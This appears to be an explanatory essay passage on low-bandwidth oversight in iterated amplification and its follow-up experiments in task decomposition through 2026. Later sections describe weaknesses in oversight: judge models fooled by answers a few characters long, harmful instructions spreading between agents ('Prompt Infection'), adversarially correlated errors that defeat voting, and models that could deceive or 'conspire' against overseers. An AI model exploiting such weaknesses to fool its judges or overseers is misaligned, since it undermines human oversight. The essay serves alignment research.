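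The calculation assumes that failures are independent. They aren't independent under a shared attack, so the smaller tree may be no safer than the larger one in that case. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the builder a single, carefully chosen question and no outside material. The builder could still come up with dangerous arguments itself, and it might do so while designing a new kind of reasoner because that work is open-ended.

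A secure overseer would still solve only part of the problem. In another comment on the essay, a reader distinguished choosing a training target, meaning a definition of good behaviour that a system could in principle learn, from hitting it. Evolution missed its target when it selected for reproductive success and produced humans, who often pursue other things. The commenter thought IDA made real progress on choosing a target but was very worried about hitting it, both for IDA and probably for every approach based on machine learning. Restricting what the overseer reads protects the target, but the distilled model could still learn something else.

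### Where the discussion went next

Zhu's July 2018 FAQ cited Saunders's section on the low-bandwidth overseer among the references for Christiano's main open problems. One problem was whether people could safely split every task they care about without, in effect, building an aligned AI "out of human transistors", and another was how to formalise corrigibility. These match Saunders's first two prerequisites. Metaphilosophy was not on the list by name, though Zhu thought that formalising corrigibility might require substantial progress on MIRI-style research. The other two problems were guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case and extracting useful information from a model's internal reasoning, both of which bear on whether training achieves its aim.

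In early 2019, Christiano tried to define universality more precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a group of reasoners is universal if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation, including a neural network that might be trying to trick it. Let E stand for an observer's expectations, E₁ for the group's and E₂ for the computation's. The group "dominates" the computation, in the observer's eyes, if

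E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. If the observer learns that the group puts the chance of rain at 30% and the network puts it at 70%, the observer should expect rain with a probability of 30%.

Low-bandwidth oversight has trouble meeting this definition. The observer will defer to the group on everything only if the group knows everything the observer knows. A bilingual observer who can read a whole sentence has views about its meaning that a group working from fragments may lack, so the group fails the test even if it can reason to any depth. Christiano did not think removing the limits would help, because he expected people to behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs. He still imagined restricting the human to a small set of inputs.

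He suggested judging the group from an equally limited point of view, though he saw that this raised the question of how to tell whether the limited view was good enough. A commenter said that the sensible default was not to trust it. Christiano compared this to judging an AI as if you knew little chemistry. If you would expect the AI to turn out well, he replied, you should be fairly happy, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee. But people can name chemistry and check it separately, whereas nobody can fully describe the knowledge that a low-bandwidth overseer lacks. On Dai's account, that knowledge includes much of what people use to understand one another. Christiano regarded the difficulty as a sign that the definition needed work.

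Saunders returned to the overseer's role in another post in 2019, describing three ways to picture HCH. In the first, a worker called Bob, hired through an online marketplace, uses his own judgment to split up whatever question he receives. In the second, a safety team led by Alice writes out 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and code to combine the answers, and a lookup table replaces Bob. In the third, Bob works from a manual that Alice's team has written and tested. Saunders argued that Bob's good intentions were not enough to make the first arrangement safe at scale, since the group might accidentally hand control to a dangerous process. He thought much of the safety would have to come from the design work in the other two.

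A commenter replied that this gave up one of the main attractions of Christiano's approach, which was that it could learn human reasoning without researchers first having to solve every important problem of reasoning. With a lookup table, or with a Bob who only applies the manual, researchers would again have to solve those problems in advance. A further reply accepted this "to some extent". Bob can recognise a question with a typo, where a table would fail, but a low-bandwidth Bob sees too little to notice much else. Designers could make the table more robust by adding misspelled versions of each question and a thousand sanity checks. The task might then be easier than MIRI's, but the designers would still need a way to correct every kind of mistake that could arise in the reasoning.

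By late 2019, at least one researcher in these discussions had moved away from the low-bandwidth version. In a comment on a proposal for training safer models, the researcher called low bandwidth unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs. The researcher also expected the human to drop out early, once the model had learned to split tasks itself. Another participant asked whether Christiano agreed, recalling that Christiano had still been "50/50" between the two overseers when he last discussed them. If that recollection was right, Christiano was less committed to low bandwidth than Saunders had believed.

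## Experiments on splitting tasks into small pieces, 2018 to 2026

Saunders, Dai and Christiano argued mostly from imagined cases, because in 2018 hardly anyone had tried to split real work into very small pieces. Researchers have since tried it with people and AI models. Most measured capability (whether the group could do the task) or reliability (how often it made mistakes). Very few measured resistance to attack, although attacks were Christiano's reason for limiting what the overseer reads.

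### Early tests with programs and people

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested IDA itself about six months after Saunders's essay. They trained a model on five kinds of toy problem, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Instead of a human overseer, a hand-written program split each question while looking at only small parts of the data. A question about applying a rearrangement 64 times can become two questions about applying it 32 times. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

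This result shows that distillation can keep up with an overseer who improves as the assistants do. It isn't evidence that people can find good ways to split tasks, because the program already contained them. Like a low-bandwidth overseer, the program read only small inputs, but nobody tried to attack it.

Ought worked with people, and its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes workers with 15 minutes each, including designs in which they pass data on unread. It also describes how a large group could fail even if no worker makes a visible mistake, because nobody sees the whole. Ought (2020) then tested whether groups could tell true claims about film reviews from false ones. Each participant saw one step of a short argument, without the review or the other steps. Judgements of the main claim alone were no better than chance, while groups that also examined one or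 two levels of supporting argument did better. However, participants disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers. Participants had little context, but they read ordinary language freely, so the experiment still tested high-bandwidth overseers.

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, programmers passed unfinished problems to one another after short turns. One participant recalled that writing a fast test for prime numbers was a good ten-minute task because it didn't require understanding the full problem. Someone could name this task and hand it over, which they couldn't do with a feel for which approach would work.

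In 2021, OpenAI applied the idea to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised passages and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge each stage without reading the book. Readers who knew the book gave about 5% of the final summaries a score of six out of seven, roughly the average for human-written summaries. Many of the others read like lists of events. Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant. Most work on splitting tasks moved to language models, where thousands of calls cost little.

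### A model that handles a text without reading all of it

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the closest recent parallel to passing inputs on unread. The system stores the user's text in a programming environment. At first, the main model is given only basic information about the text, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send parts to helper models. The environment stores the replies, and the main model receives only a shortened version of what its code prints.

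Suppose a user supplies a file of 3,000 questions and asks how many of them are about places. The main model can write a loop that sends each question to a helper, asks what the question is about, and counts the replies that say it is about a place, so the main model never has to read the questions.

The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the average cost per task in brackets. CodeQA consists of questions about a body of code, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires interpreting nearly every entry in a file, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair. "Summarising" means condensing the text whenever it fills the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once.

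| Task | GPT-5 alone | Summarising | Stored text, no helpers | One layer of helpers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 (text too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
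| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Much of the gain comes from storing the text outside the model. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it could keep the documents in a file, which beat every recursive version. Helpers mattered more on OOLONG, where GPT-5 without them did worse than when it read the whole file itself.

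Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two open models and got less encouraging results. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by itself, 60.0 with one layer and 55.0 with two. On a simple search for a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 100 to 85 and then 70, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Wang also reported that one layer raised DeepSeek from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG, but this gain is doubtful because the model had found the answers in the run that scored zero and lost the marks by giving long explanations in the wrong format. Wang ran only 20 questions once in each condition, so the fall from 100 to 85 amounts to three questions. Still, a second layer also hurt in the original experiment, where it cut Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues blamed coding mistakes that spread through the layers.

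Training can make the splitting more reliable. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a recursive system on short tasks and found it could handle versions of them 2 to 64 times longer. The main model reused the same kind of program, and each helper still received a piece of familiar size. The skill transferred poorly to tasks with a different structure. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of their stronger model only from 46.1 to 48.5.

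They reached 58.5 differently, by having Claude Opus 5.5 study examples from each benchmark, find a good way to split the task and build practice problems around it. The trained model, RLM-27B, also finished in about a third as many turns. This is closer to the overseer's manual Saunders describes than to a system that works out for itself how to split unfamiliar questions, although here an AI wrote most of the manual.

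None of these systems is a low-bandwidth overseer. RLM-27B's helpers together read an average of 276,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task over about 100 calls, or roughly 2,000 words per call. Christiano's limit of 10⁸ possible messages would allow about five words of ordinary prose. The main model first sees an extract from the text, so an attacker who wrote the text would also control the extract and know where to put an attack. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a variant in which each running copy reads only the text of its own subproblem, but it does not limit what the subproblem may contain.

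### A million steps, one position at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to a small input set. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone were reliable only up to five or six disks.

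Their system, MAKER, gives each step to fresh agents. An agent receives the rules, a winning strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of confusion. If each agent is right with probability p, errors are independent and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is

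P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999, a single vote per step gives almost no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that they estimated would save thousands of dollars compared with other proprietary models. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one step took 18 rounds of voting.

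A correct run passes through about a million positions, far fewer than 10⁸, so developers could check the right response to each one in advance. The fixed format also prevents an agent from sending the next one a persuasive message. In these respects, MAKER is the closest of the recent experiments to Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer. But it was tested on a puzzle whose positions cannot contain a threat or an argument, and people supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues suggested that narrow roles would make agents easier to audit and less able to collude, but did not test this. They also left open which important problems people could split so finely. In a preliminary experiment, agents that split the task themselves had promising results on multiplying long numbers.

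Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a weakness in the voting with a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces have to change places. A solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 168 when n is 12. They gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, with votes on each move. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 but only 16% with n = 12. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so voting could not reliably correct it.

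More votes make this worse. If an agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the correct answer wins about 23% of votes that require a lead of three, and less than 2% of votes that require a lead of ten. *DIANOIA* (2026), which covers groups of reasoning models, makes the general point that voting helps less as errors become correlated. In the worst case, which is the one that worried Christiano, the correlation is adversarial and voting doesn't help at all.

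Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate at n = 12 to 56% by having the model forecast eight moves ahead whenever the agents disagreed, then combining several forecasts. The agents needed a larger task, in which a bad move could lead to a visible contradiction, but not larger inputs, since each forecast still started from a single position. Different models also failed on different moves, so mixing models might help.

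### Abilities that stay whole

These successes do little to answer Dai's translation example. On OOLONG, the system splits the file, but each helper still reads a complete entry and recognises what kind of question it is, using knowledge that nobody has broken into smaller steps. Dai's translator loses the skill of translating because the limit splits the sentence itself. Towers of Hanoi avoids the problem in another way, since a short written rule determines every move.

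Philosophical judgement is harder to achieve. Developers can train these systems and compare ways of splitting because the tasks have known answers. Nobody knows which theory of rational choice an AI should use, and a vote among agents would show only which view was most common.

Splitting work also has costs on ordinary research tasks. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, modelled a task that needs N separate findings, which k layers of agents summarise and pass up to the top. The expected number that arrive is

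Y = Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N¹⁻ᵟ,

where C is the chance that a single item survives one summary, μ is the chance that an agent understands its instructions, and δ measures how much a crowded context hurts. Logs of working AI agents gave estimates of C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34. With 10,000 findings, one agent reading everything would retain about 250, and two layers would deliver about 134. In return, the agent at the top of the two layers would read about 100 items instead of 10,000, so it would have far fewer chances to take in an error.

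This puts rough numbers on a trade-off like the one Saunders described between competence and safety. The loss may be overstated, because the estimate of C counts a search result as lost if the agent's next message doesn't mention it, even if the result was irrelevant. The protection may be overstated too. In the model, an error disappears with the agent that read it, but in practice an attack might survive in the summary that the agent passes up.

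People given a task already split into pieces can also become worse at catching mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible deception by AI systems and plans that might be unsafe. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on items that Gemini got wrong when answering alone, the help lowered their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also recognised 84.9% of unsafe plans with the help, compared with 89.7% without it.

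The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. In one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. These were high-bandwidth overseers, and the result is a bad sign for that version of IDA. An amplified overseer has to catch the mistakes of the model in training, but assistance made those mistakes harder to catch even though it slightly improved average performance.

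### Misled judges and spreading attacks

None of the experiments above tested whether someone could corrupt a worker by choosing what it read. Other research suggests that even short inputs can mislead AI models. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that models acting as judges sometimes accepted answers that were only a few characters long and contained no solution. Christiano's estimate of a safe number of questions was for a careful human. A lookup table of human responses would avoid this weakness, but a model trained to imitate the table might not.

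Saunders's fear that one corrupted copy would corrupt others also has some support. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari reported in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that harmful instructions could spread from one AI agent to others, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Those agents exchanged free text, so the finding is evidence against high-bandwidth groups but does not show how well agents limited to a fixed list of messages would resist such instructions.

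### Where the idea stands in 2026

No major developer has publicly described training a model with a low-bandwidth overseer. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats AI-assisted oversight as a subject for further research and focuses on debate between models. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people's ability to split tasks is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong AI to do the splitting.

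Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which now works on a different approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post giving one ARC researcher's personal view, describes trying to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing its internal structure, without waiting for it to do so in a test. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. The researcher hopes to break a model into pieces "that can't conspire against you". Simple pieces are not enough, because a network of neurons can be deceptive even though a single neuron cannot. Langlois had made much the same objection to meta-execution in 2018.

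*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, still uses the name IDA. In it, a fictional company lets copies of a model think for longer and work in parallel, then trains a new model to reach the same results faster. This is the loop Christiano described, but the company uses it to make its models more capable, and nothing restricts what an overseer reads.
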